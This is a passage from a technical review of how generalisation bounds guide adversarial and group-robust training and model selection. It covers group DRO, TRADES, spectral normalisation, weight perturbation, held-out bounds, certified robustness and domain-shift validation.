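Distribution shift raises a similar problem. *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID* (2026) reports that shifts can substantially change how well many measures predict performance, while a smaller group stays comparatively stable. A measure's success on clean test data is therefore weak evidence that it will rank models correctly after a shift.

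Before relying on any of these measures, an engineer can test it by retraining just one candidate with a new random seed and a slightly different learning rate. If the candidate's robust error stays about the same but the measure changes by more than it differs between the candidates, the engineer cannot trust it to rank them.

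## Training with terms taken from bounds

Researchers also use bounds in a weaker way, to design training objectives. They keep the form of a bound, replace its constants with tuned ones, and train a model to minimise the result.

With the original constants, the complexity term of a deep network would dominate the sum, and minimising the sum exactly would shrink the weights towards zero and produce a classifier no better than guessing. If the constants are reduced, the sum is no longer an upper bound on the risk. The original theorem may still apply to the trained model, but the bound it gives uses the original constants and is far above 100%.

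A term used in this way can improve training and still leave open whether the bound explains the improvement.

### Groups of unequal size

Group DRO minimises the largest of the groups' average losses. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and multiplies each training step by the weight of the example's group. They tried it on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Accuracy depended on both the training objective and the strength of the penalty on squared weights:

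| Training | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Difference | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, default penalty | 99.9% | 41.1% | 58.8 points | 94.8% |
| DRO, default penalty | 100.0% | 41.1% | 58.9 points | 94.7% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 2.6 points | 95.8% |
| DRO, strong penalty | 93.4% | 86.7% | 6.7 points | 93.5% |

With the default penalty, the network fits every group almost perfectly, which leaves DRO nothing to improve. A penalty 1,000 times stronger prevents the perfect fit and nearly closes the gap, but ordinary training then sacrifices the rare group. DRO keeps that group's training error low, so the small gap becomes useful. In terms of a bound, the penalty works on the complexity term and DRO on the training term, and on CelebA neither was enough alone. (On the Waterbirds images, DRO with the default penalty did help, raising worst-group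 test accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%.)

Even with DRO and a strong penalty, the gap on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this with their group-size penalty, which shrinks with more data as a complexity term does:

$$\min_f\;\max_g\;\Big\{R_{n,g}(f)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}.$$

Here R_{n,g} is the average training loss in group g, n_g is the number of training examples in that group, and C is a tuned constant. The added terms for C = 2 are given below, where the three larger group sizes are estimates from the 95-to-5 split that Sagawa and colleagues used to build the dataset.

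| Group | Training images | Added term |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | About 3,500 | 0.034 |
| Waterbirds on water | About 1,060 | 0.061 |
| Landbirds on water | About 180 | 0.149 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0.267 |

The added terms do not depend on the weights, so they would have no effect on ordinary training. In DRO, they change which group has the largest sum of training loss and added term. Landbirds on land have a larger sum than waterbirds on land only if their training loss is more than 0.233 higher, so training concentrates on waterbirds on land, the rare group.

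This raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%, because the gaps differed less between groups and there was less to correct.

Sagawa and colleagues tried C = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and chose the value with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. The standard bound suggests a larger value than the one they chose. Its confidence term has the same form, with C ≈ 4.1 for a loss of at most 1 and δ = 0.05, and the complexity term would add to that. At C = 4, however, the method overcompensated, and the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones. The comparison with the bound is rough because the training loss has no upper limit.

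The form of the term is only partly right, because the smallest group's term is 7.9 times the largest group's for any C, while the measured accuracy gaps differed by a factor of 15.4.

### The class that fails most

Adversarially trained networks can be much weaker on some classes than on others, even when every class has the same number of images. Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, treat the classes as groups. For K equally large classes and a loss of at most 1, they bound the worst-case risk R̃_k of the worst class:

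$$\max_k \tilde R_k(f)\;\le\;\max_k \tilde R_{n,k}(f)+2\max_k\mathfrak{R}_{S_k}(\tilde H)+3\sqrt{\frac{K\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

S_k is the part of the training sample that belongs to class k. Each class has only n/K examples, so on CIFAR-10 the confidence term is 5.8 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the average over all classes. Strictly, it should be 7.3, because δ must be split across the ten classes.

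An adjustment for class size would do nothing here, since the sizes are equal. Li and Liu keep only the maximum over classes. After each pass through the data, their method measures the loss of every class on validation images and gives class k a weight proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{t}L_k^{(t)}\Big),$$

where L_k^{(t)} is the validation loss after pass t and η is a tuned constant. If one class's loss exceeds another's by 0.5 on every pass and η is 0.1, its weight is 2.7 times as large after 20 passes. The average loss over all classes also gets a weight, so that training does not neglect it.

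With η = 0.1, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 30.1% of the worst class under AutoAttack, up from 21.7% without the class weights. Average robust accuracy fell from 48.64% to 46.04%. Raising η to 0.5 increased worst-class accuracy by one more point but lowered the average by another two. The bound concerns only the worst class, so it can't be used to decide whether this trade-off is worthwhile.

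### TRADES and the boundary error

The bound behind TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, contains no sample-size term. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) first split robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of unperturbed examples that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attack can push across the decision boundary. If a classifier gets 15% of examples wrong and an attack can push another 30% across the boundary, its robust error is 45%.

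Both parts count mistakes, which gradient methods can't minimise directly, so Zhang and colleagues replace the counts with a smoother surrogate loss φ. For a classifier that predicts the sign of a score f(x), and for any a > 0,

$$\tilde R(f)-R^*\;\le\;\psi^{-1}\big(R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^*\big)+\mathbb{E}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\varphi\big(f(x)f(x')/a\big).$$

R̃ is the robust error and R* is the lowest natural error any classifier can reach. R_φ is the surrogate risk on clean data, R_φ* is its lowest value, and ψ⁻¹ converts excess surrogate risk into excess error. For the hinge loss, ψ⁻¹ is the identity. The last term is at least as large as the boundary error. If a perturbation can move an example to the boundary or across it, some x′ has a score that is zero or has the opposite sign. The product f(x)f(x′) is then at most zero, and φ is at least 1 for such values, so the example adds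 at least 1 to the sum being averaged.

In training, this becomes

$$\min_f\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\mathcal L\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+b\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L\big(f(x_i),f(x_i')\big)\Big],$$

where 𝓛 is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. The first term rewards correct predictions on clean images, and the second penalises predictions that change under attack. The weight b is new. In the theorem, the second term has a weight of 1 and the free constant a sits inside the loss. Zhang and colleagues leave out ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and rely on b to make up for it. They also leave the finite-sample analysis to future work.

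The bound exceeded the robust error by less than 0.7 percentage points on MNIST test images of ones and threes. This gap is small in absolute terms, but the robust error was only about 0.6%, so the bound was roughly twice the error.

On CIFAR-10, raising b from 0.1 to 5 increased a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 26.53% to 50.64% but reduced its clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. In the main comparison, a wide residual network trained with b = 6 reached 56.61% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 47.04% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. With b = 1, the weight in the theorem, it reached 49.14%, so nearly four fifths of the gain came from raising b from 1 to 6.

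Most of the gain from TRADES disappeared in a later comparison. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), Wu and colleagues trained the same kind of network with standard adversarial training and with TRADES, and took the best checkpoint of each run. Standard adversarial training reached 56.10% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 52.60% under AutoAttack, while TRADES reached 56.33% and 53.08%. Much of the original difference may therefore have come from how the baseline was trained and when training stopped.

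Kim and colleagues later found that networks with a lower value of this smoothness penalty tended to have larger robust generalisation gaps. This finding does not contradict the theorem, which compares two quantities on the true distribution and does not concern the gap between training and test performance. But it does mean that TRADES cannot be cited as a success for generalisation bounds.

### Limiting how far a layer can stretch its input

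Spectral normalisation does come from a generalisation bound. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, proved PAC-Bayes bounds for adversarially trained networks that grow with the product of the layers' spectral norms. Their method limits each factor of that product. After every training step, it replaces a layer's weight matrix W with

$$\frac{W}{\max(1,\;\|W\|_2/\beta)},$$

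where β is the largest spectral norm allowed. With β = 1.6, a layer of norm 4.8 shrinks to a third of its size and a layer of norm 1.2 stays as it is. Five layers can then stretch an input by a factor of at most 1.6⁵, or about 10.5.

Farnia and colleagues chose β from four to six values, using 500 validation images. They compared test accuracy with and without the limit for 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method. Accuracy rose with the limit in 31 and stayed the same in 11. For AlexNet, an early image network, on CIFAR-10 under an iterated gradient attack, test accuracy rose from 50% to 62% and training accuracy fell from 99% to 92%, so the gap between them shrank from 49 points to 30. No result got worse, but "no limit" was among the options, so they could reject the method wherever validation showed that it did harm, as they did three times.

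The limit also made the margin bounds for adversarially trained AlexNet tighter by a factor of about 10⁵. The gap narrowed by 19 points, so the bound indicated the direction of the improvement but gave no usable estimate of its size. The theorems for attacked data require smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, but the method helped at least as much where they did not apply. Ordinary AlexNet, which uses ReLU, gained 12 points, while a version with smooth activations gained 8.

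An older version of spectral normalisation divides by the norm of a convolution's small filter instead of the norm of the whole layer. With β = 1.6 in both versions, the older one left the two convolutional layers with whole-layer norms of 7.72 and 7.45, and its validation accuracy under attack was 55%, compared with 60% for the newer version. This supports limiting the whole-layer norm, which is the norm used in the bound, though a smaller β might have improved the older version's accuracy.

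### Perturbing the weights

Wu and colleagues based their method on the flatness term in a PAC-Bayes bound. Let u be random Gaussian noise added to the weights w. Then, up to details of the constants,

$$\mathbb{E}_u\tilde R(w+u)\;\le\;\tilde R_n(w)+\big\{\mathbb{E}_u\tilde R_n(w+u)-\tilde R_n(w)\big\}+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\log(2n/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The term in braces is the rise in training error that the noise causes. If the noise is proportional to the size of the weights, the last term is a constant, and what remains to minimise is the training error of the perturbed network. Wu and colleagues then replace the random noise with the worst perturbation v of limited size:

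$$\min_w\;\max_{\|v_j\|\le r\|w_j\|}\;\tilde R_n(w+v).$$

Here w_j and v_j are the weights and the perturbation of layer j. Each training step attacks the images, then moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on the attacked images. It computes the update at the moved weights, then removes the perturbation. This adds about 8% to the training time. The limit r is relative because multiplying one ReLU layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

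With r = 0.005, the best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 rose from 52.79% to 55.39%. The method also raised the AutoAttack accuracy of the wide network trained with TRADES from 53.08% to 56.17%, a much larger gain than TRADES made over standard training. Values of r between 0.001 and 0.005 worked well. At 0.02, the loss was flattest and the gap smallest, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they strengthened weight decay.

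The bound gives weak support for this method because it averages over random noise, and so directly suggests training with random noise instead. Wu and colleagues tried that, but it brought almost no improvement up to r = 0.3 and did harm from r = 0.6. At r = 1 it flattened the loss about as much as the worst-case version did at r = 0.005, but the network became hard to train.

Replacing an average by a maximum is safe only if the maximum covers the same perturbations. For a network with ten million weights, Gaussian noise with a typical length of 0.5% of the weight vector's length has a standard deviation in each direction of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ times the weight vector's length. If the prior has the same spread and is centred on zero, the divergence is 2 × 10¹¹. With 50,000 images, the last term of the bound is then about 8,000. Noise large enough to make that term small would lie far outside the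 region that the method searches.

Later work also questioned what the perturbation does. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) objects that earlier evidence of flatness was only visual, and that it was unclear whether the loss became flatter in the adversarial directions. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the gain mainly to less robust overfitting. Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the perturbation raised accuracy by more than 10 points at the end of training (from 44.44% to 54.73%) but by 2.6 points at the best checkpoint.

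### From a training gain to an explanation

Suppose a penalty taken from a bound lowers the robust error. For the bound to explain this, its complexity term should have fallen and the gap with it, and an equally well-tuned penalty without that term should have done less. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because almost any restraint on an overfitting network helps. Several of the papers include a rival method:

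| Measure of accuracy | Baseline | Method based on a bound | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group, Waterbirds | 63.7% | 91.4% | 88.0%, extra weight on small groups |
| Worst group, CelebA | 47.8% | 88.9% | 83.3%, extra weight on small groups |
| Worst group, MultiNLI | 66.4% | 77.7% | 64.8%, extra weight on small groups |
| AlexNet under attack, CIFAR-10 | 48% | 60%, spectral normalisation | 55%, weight decay |
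| Worst class under AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | 21.7% | 30.1% | 29.2%, costs set by class |

The first three rows come from Sagawa and colleagues, who tuned weight penalties and stopping times for every method. On the two image datasets, the rival method achieved more than 85% of DRO's gain by sampling all groups equally often. On MultiNLI, where a model must label sentence pairs as agreeing, contradicting or neither, the rival did worse than ordinary training, while DRO gained 11 points. This is good evidence for minimising the maximum over groups, but not for the complexity term, because the MultiNLI runs used no size adjustment. The complexity term also implies a stronger weight penalty, which did not help on MultiNLI.

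In the fourth row, weight decay achieved more than half the gain of spectral normalisation, even though it was tried at only one setting and Farnia and colleagues had tuned β for spectral normalisation. In the last row, the competing method nearly matched Li and Liu's on the worst class, but its average robust accuracy was 40.32%, almost 6 points lower.

Li and Liu's theorem covers every classifier in the class, including those trained by the rival methods, although they write that it holds only for methods that minimise worst-class risk. The theorem could explain their method's advantage only if the terms on its right-hand side were smaller for their networks, and the accuracy figures alone cannot establish that.

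Wu and colleagues found that adversarial weight perturbation outperformed two weight penalties and two forms of image augmentation, using settings tuned in earlier work. None of those four methods beat standard adversarial training with early stopping. The perturbation therefore does more than restrain the network in a generic way, but random noise, the version closest to the bound, failed in the same experiments.

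A quantity can be useful in training even where it correlates poorly with the generalisation gap, as Kim and colleagues note of flatness. Limiting the quantity during training changes the network, whereas a comparison of its values across finished networks is also affected by every other difference between them.

### Whether the tuned constants do the work

The gains may come from the choice of constants rather than from the bounds. TRADES gained about 2 points over its original baseline with the theorem's own weight and nearly 10 with a tuned weight. Li and Liu also changed the weight of a single weak class by hand instead of using their algorithm. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 improved worst-class robust accuracy by 23.1% and lowered the average by only 0.09%. Raising it further to 0.25 lowered both.

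An engineer can use the form of a bound to decide where to put the constants and how many to tune. With four groups, only the differences between the added terms matter, so tuning them freely means choosing three numbers. Trying six values for each would take 6³ = 216 training runs, whereas the rule C/√n_g takes six because only C is tuned. With ten classes, free tuning would take 6⁹ runs, or about 10 million, while Li and Liu's rule again has one constant. Similarly, a single relative limit r replaces a separate limit for every layer of a network.

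Having only one constant to tune reduces the work, but it does not show that 1/√n_g is the correct form. A rule that used 1/n_g would also have one constant and favour the small groups. On Waterbirds, its largest term would be about 60 times its smallest, compared with 7.9 times for the square root and 15.4 times for the measured gaps. The square root is closer to the measured ratio, but a power between the two would fit better. To justify the bound's square root, one would have to tune C separately for several powers and find that the square root gave the best worst-group accuracy.

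The form also takes the list of groups as given. Sagawa and colleagues tested DRO on CelebA with a flawed list. They replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for DRO with the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training.

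## Selecting models on held-out data

An engineer can also choose between models without these complexity terms, by keeping some labelled examples out of training and picking the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on them. This method has its own upper bound on the risk, which has a short proof and does not depend on how rich the models are.

### The held-out bound

Suppose training finishes before anyone looks at the m held-out examples. The model's mistakes on them then behave like m independent tosses of a biased coin, where the chance of a mistake is the true error R. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error R_m falls more than t below R with probability at most exp(−2mt²). With k candidates, the union bound multiplies this probability by k. Setting the product equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all k candidates at once,

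$$R(f_j)\;\le\;R_m(f_j)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With δ = 0.05, the added term has these values:

| Held-out examples | Candidates | Added term |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.2 points |
| 10,000 | 1,344 | 2.3 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.9 points |
| 56 | 1 | 16 points |

The second row would cover all the networks that Kim and colleagues trained. For networks of that kind, the norm-based complexity terms exceed 10⁹.

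The added term is the same for every candidate, so the bound ranks them by measured error alone. With 10,000 examples and 1,344 candidates, the bound also implies, with 95% probability, that the selected model's true error is at most 3.7 percentage points above that of the best candidate. Comparisons between two similar models are usually more precise, because both are tested on the same examples. If two networks with error rates near 45% disagree on only 10% of the examples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, compared with 0.7 if each had its own test set.

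The candidates must not depend on the held-out examples. An engineer who trains a new model in response to the held-out results has in effect searched more than k candidates. The usual precaution is to choose the model on a validation set and compute the final figure on a separate test set. The bound on that figure then needs only the term for k = 1.

All of this still holds if a mistake means that some perturbation within radius ε makes the model's prediction wrong, but it is hard to find out whether such a perturbation exists.

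### Attacks and certificates

An attack such as PGD can underestimate the robust error, because a stronger attack may succeed where it fails. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network that classified 51.31% of test images correctly under 50-step PGD at ε = 8/255, but only 42.43% under AutoAttack. Using more held-out images would not correct this 9-point difference. Clean accuracy is an even worse guide. In the same experiments, training on one-step attacks gave the highest clean accuracy of four methods, 84.89%, but zero accuracy under AutoAttack.

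Certificates, by contrast, can underestimate robustness. A certificate proves that no permitted perturbation changes a prediction, and an example without a proof counts as a mistake even if no attack on it could succeed. One way to get a proof is interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on the values each unit can take. Suppose two units both copy an input x, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0, but if x can lie between 0.9 and 1.1, interval arithmetic treats the units as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Verifiers can tighten such ranges by splitting a problem into cases, though the number of cases may grow exponentially.

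Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured both sides. Their method starts from an adversarially trained network, the teacher. It trains a second network to match the teacher's clean predictions on attacked images, while also lowering a loss computed from interval bounds. They compared it with CC-DIST, which copies the teacher's internal features instead. The last column below follows from the two accuracies before it:

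| CIFAR-10 network | ε | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy | Range for robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% | 58.0% to 100% |
| Melis and colleagues' method | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 63.3% to 64.2% |
| Melis and colleagues' method | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% | 31.6% to 34.8% |
| CC-DIST | 2/255 | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% | 30.0% to 40.2% |

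At ε = 8/255, the certified network's range is less than a point wide. The teacher's is almost useless, because the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within its limit of 1,000 seconds each. AutoAttack accuracy favours the teacher, while certified accuracy favours the certified network. Since the ranges overlap, these data cannot settle which network is more robust. The same is true at ε = 2/255. The engineer has to decide whether a proven 35.84% is worth more than an unproven 41.99%, and whether it is worth losing 20 points of clean accuracy.

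The choice of measure also affects tuning. When Melis and colleagues reduced the weight on the interval loss for a network trained on TinyImageNet, AutoAttack accuracy kept rising, but certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

A generalisation bound on worst-case risk is an upper limit, so the right comparison is with the certified error on held-out data plus the held-out term. For the certified network at ε = 8/255, that sum is 64.2 + 1.2 = 65.4%, provided that the 10,000 images were not used to choose its settings. A theoretical bound above 65.4% gives the engineer no new information about this network. The attack error is useful as a check. If a bound lies below it by more than sampling error can explain, the bound has failed or does not cover that attack. A bound's slack is at most its distance above the attack error and at least its distance above the certified error.

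Attack results and certified accuracy are comparable only if they refer to the same classifier, examples and norm. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports attack results up to 30 points better than certified accuracy, and attributes the difference to using only 200 noisy copies of each input. The small sample does limit the certificate. With noise of standard deviation 0.25 and a 0.1% chance of error, 200 unanimous copies certify a radius of about 0.46, whereas 10,000 certify about 0.8. But the paper counts attack results only among inputs that the model originally classified correctly, while certified accuracy counts all inputs. It also compares an ℓ∞ attack with an ℓ2 certificate of the same numerical radius, though it rightly warns that the certificate does not cover the whole attack.

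The mismatch between norms can be large. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) builds networks whose output cannot change faster than their input, so the margin directly gives a certified ℓ2 radius. On ImageNet, 40.7% of images are certifiably correct at radius 36/255, and on CIFAR-10, 54.5% are at radius 108/255. But an ℓ∞ attack that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 443/255, about four times the CIFAR-10 radius.

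### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

Held-out data are especially useful in adversarial training, because the last network of a run is often not the best. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured the cost of robust overfitting, the late rise in robust test error, under PGD:

| Data | Attack | Lowest robust test error | End of training |
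|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The third column is slightly optimistic because it uses the test images to choose the checkpoint (the network saved at one point in training). To avoid this, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to choose a ResNet-18 checkpoint. That checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on the test images.

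The held-out bound would not have predicted such a good result, because its added term is 6.4 points for 200 checkpoints and 1,000 images. The bound allows for 200 unrelated models, but neighbouring checkpoints make mostly the same mistakes. Even a nearly tight bound can therefore greatly overstate how much a selection rule will lose.

Choosing the checkpoint well reduced robust error about as much as several years of new methods did. The published robust error of TRADES, 43.4%, also came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Standard adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3% with the same architecture and attack, though they again chose the checkpoint using test images. *CTBENCH* (2024) found a similar pattern in certified training. The claimed advantage of recent algorithms shrank considerably once the older ones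 had well-tuned settings and a fair training schedule.

Early stopping gave lower robust error than penalties of the kind that bounds suggest. Rice and colleagues trained networks to the end with the best setting of each method, and robust error was 55.2% with weight decay, 53.0% with an ℓ₁ penalty and 48.8% with cutout, which masks part of each image. Early stopping based on a validation set gave 46.9%. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by another classifier, which lowered the error to 40.2%.

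Their results also show why it would be hard to choose the stopping time with a single complexity term. Longer training and wider networks both help a model fit the training data. But longer training raised the robust test error at every width, whereas very wide networks had lower error than narrower ones, both at their best checkpoint and at the end of training. A term that counted both changes as added complexity would mispredict how one of them affects the error.

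### A possible cause in the attack

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, trace robust overfitting to the sign function in PGD. Their bound depends on expansiveness, which is how much the perturbation of an image can change when the weights change slightly. The sign function makes expansiveness very large. If the gradient at a pixel is 0.001 for one network and −0.001 for another, PGD moves the pixel a full step up for the first and a full step down for the second. Such jumps make two training runs diverge, as in the earlier stability bounds.

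For perturbations with limited expansiveness, the bound on the generalisation gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. When PGD with the sign function defines the error, the bound approaches a constant as n grows. This constant is at most 2ε√d times the slope of the loss with respect to the input, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, 2ε√d is about 3.5. If the loss ranges from 0 to 1, the gap cannot exceed 1, so the constant is informative only if the slope is below about 0.29.

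To test the idea, Tian and Mao replaced the sign of the gradient g with tanh(ag), a smooth curve that approaches the sign function as a grows. With a = 100,000, the networks overfitted as usual. With a = 10, the test error no longer rose late in training, and the gap was smaller. Despite the smaller gap, these networks were vulnerable to ordinary PGD even on the training images.

The experiment changes the strength of the attack as well as its smoothness. At a gradient of 0.001, tanh(10g) is 0.01, so the pixel moves only a hundredth of a full step. A weaker attack is easier to resist on new images, which could explain part of the smaller gap. Tian and Mao also acknowledge that an upper bound may not be enough to explain poor generalisation, since a high bound allows a large gap but does not cause one. Their account, like the one based on curvature, gives a reason to expect overfitting but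 does not identify the epoch at which to stop training. Researchers can choose that epoch using the 1,000 held-out images.

### PAC-Bayes certificates compared with a test set

PAC-Bayes bounds that stay below 100% on harder tasks usually rely on held-out data already, because the engineer trains the prior on a separate part of the sample. In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) argue that on tasks such as CIFAR-10 this becomes equivalent to a train–test split, which PAC-Bayes only complicates. They cite earlier experiments in which the posterior stayed very close to such a prior and performed no better.

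With 10,000 examples that the prior has not seen and δ = 0.05, the simpler form of the PAC-Bayes bound adds 2.0 percentage points to the measured error when the posterior equals the prior and the divergence is zero. The held-out bound adds 1.2 points for the same network and examples. If further training raises the divergence to 10, the PAC-Bayes term rises to 3.0 points, so the training improves the bound only if it lowers the measured error by more than about one point.

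Bounding the randomised classifier's error does not require PAC-Bayes either. An engineer can draw fresh weights for each test example and count the mistakes. These are still independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. If the 15,000 CIFAR-10 images that Mustafa and colleagues kept out of their prior had served only as a test set, the held-out term would have been 1.0 point.

PAC-Bayes still has one advantage. It can use the same examples to train the posterior and to support the guarantee, which matters most when data are scarce. García-Pérez and colleagues pursue this with priors that use no training data, and obtain non-vacuous bounds on ordinary CIFAR-10 error. They nevertheless describe the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than test-set estimates.

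### Small groups

A large validation set may still contain very few examples of the group that matters. With 56 examples, the size of the rarest group in the Waterbirds training data, the held-out term is 16 points for a single model. Covering four groups of that size raises it to 20, and comparing 100 models on one group raises it to 26. An exact calculation based on the number of mistakes is tighter when mistakes are rare, but even a model with no mistakes on 56 examples could have a true error of 5.2%.

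Reducing the term to 2 points for one model takes about 3,700 examples from the group. If the group makes up 1.2% of the population, as it does in that training set, a random sample would need about 320,000 images to include that many. Deliberately collecting examples of the group takes far less work, but someone has to know the group exists.

The general bounds do no better here, because the standard bound's confidence term is more than three times as large and the bound also adds a complexity term. The group adjustment that Sagawa and colleagues used in training helped, but they tuned its constant on validation data. The strongest case for using a bound is Campi and colleagues' method for support vector models, which leaves all the rare examples for training.

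### Shifts absent from the validation data

The held-out bound assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. When they do not, how a model is chosen can matter as much as how it is trained. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz examined this in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) using DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets. Each dataset contains several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained on all domains but one and tested on the one left out, using nine training methods and 20 random settings for each. With three repetitions, they trained 45,900 networks.

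They then compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings. Training-domain validation uses held-out images from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation hides each training domain in turn and averages the accuracy on the hidden ones. Test-domain validation uses images from the test domain itself, which an engineer would not normally have, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat it as an oracle and not as a valid benchmark. The table gives average test accuracy for five methods, with their rank among the nine:

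| Method | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% (3rd) | 63.8% (4th) | 68.9% (6th) |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0% (8th) | 62.9% (6th) | 69.2% (2nd) |
| Group DRO | 65.5% (9th) | 61.8% (7th) | 68.4% (8th) |
| CORAL | 67.2% (1st) | 63.9% (3rd) | 69.1% (joint 3rd) |
| MMD | 66.8% (joint 4th) | 64.7% (1st) | 69.4% (1st) |

Invariant risk minimisation learns features on which the same classifier is best in every training domain, while CORAL and MMD make the features' distributions match across domains. The rankings of all nine methods under the first and last rules agree only weakly, with a Kendall's τ of about 0.22. However, many of the differences are small, and no method beats ordinary training by more than a point on average under any rule.

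Invariant risk minimisation rises from eighth to second almost entirely because of Colored MNIST, a set of tinted digits in which the relation between colour and label changes with the domain. Its accuracy there was 51.8% with training-domain validation and 70.2% with test-domain validation. A network that relies on colour does well on images from the training domains, so validating on those images leads to the wrong settings. On the other six datasets, invariant risk minimisation comes last with test-domain validation. Group DRO also does poorly, perhaps because it protects against the worst of the training domains, and the test domain is not among them.

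Each rule depends on an assumption that the training data cannot confirm. Training-domain validation assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains, and leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that all the domains are drawn from the same distribution over domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method for generalising to new domains is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its hyperparameters.

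In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training usually improved accuracy under random perturbations more than methods designed for that purpose. An engineer would therefore often choose the same kind of training whether they validated on random perturbations or on attacks. PRBench varies the perturbations but not the domain, so its results do not show whether this holds for new domains such as cartoons or sketches.

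### Whether a bound supplies the missing knowledge

A well-known bound by Ben-David and colleagues limits the error in a new domain to at most the error in the training domain plus a measure of how far the two domains differ. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) found that this theory does not tightly explain how ordinarily trained networks perform in new domains.

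A Wasserstein bound replaces that measure with a distance. Suppose model A has a held-out loss of 0.10 and model B has one of 0.14, and their losses can rise by at most 2 and 0.5 per unit of distance. If the new distribution is at distance s, their expected losses there are at most 0.10 + 2s and 0.14 + 0.5s, apart from sampling error. Model A has the lower bound until s reaches about 0.027, after which model B does. The held-out data provide the first number in each sum but do not determine s.

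So the engineer still needs to know something about the shift to choose the radius, but the bound can help. It may be easier to judge whether the shift will exceed 0.027 than to judge which model will do better in an unseen hospital, particularly if the engineer can measure the distances between existing hospitals. The bound helps much less when the direction of the shift matters. A radius large enough to include reversed colours in Colored MNIST also includes many other changes of the same size, and a model that is robust to all of them may lose accuracy to protect against changes that never occur.

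Labelled examples from the new domain remove the need to guess the size or direction of the shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of cartoons. With 1,000 labelled cartoons and 20 candidate models, the held-out term is 5.5 percentage points.
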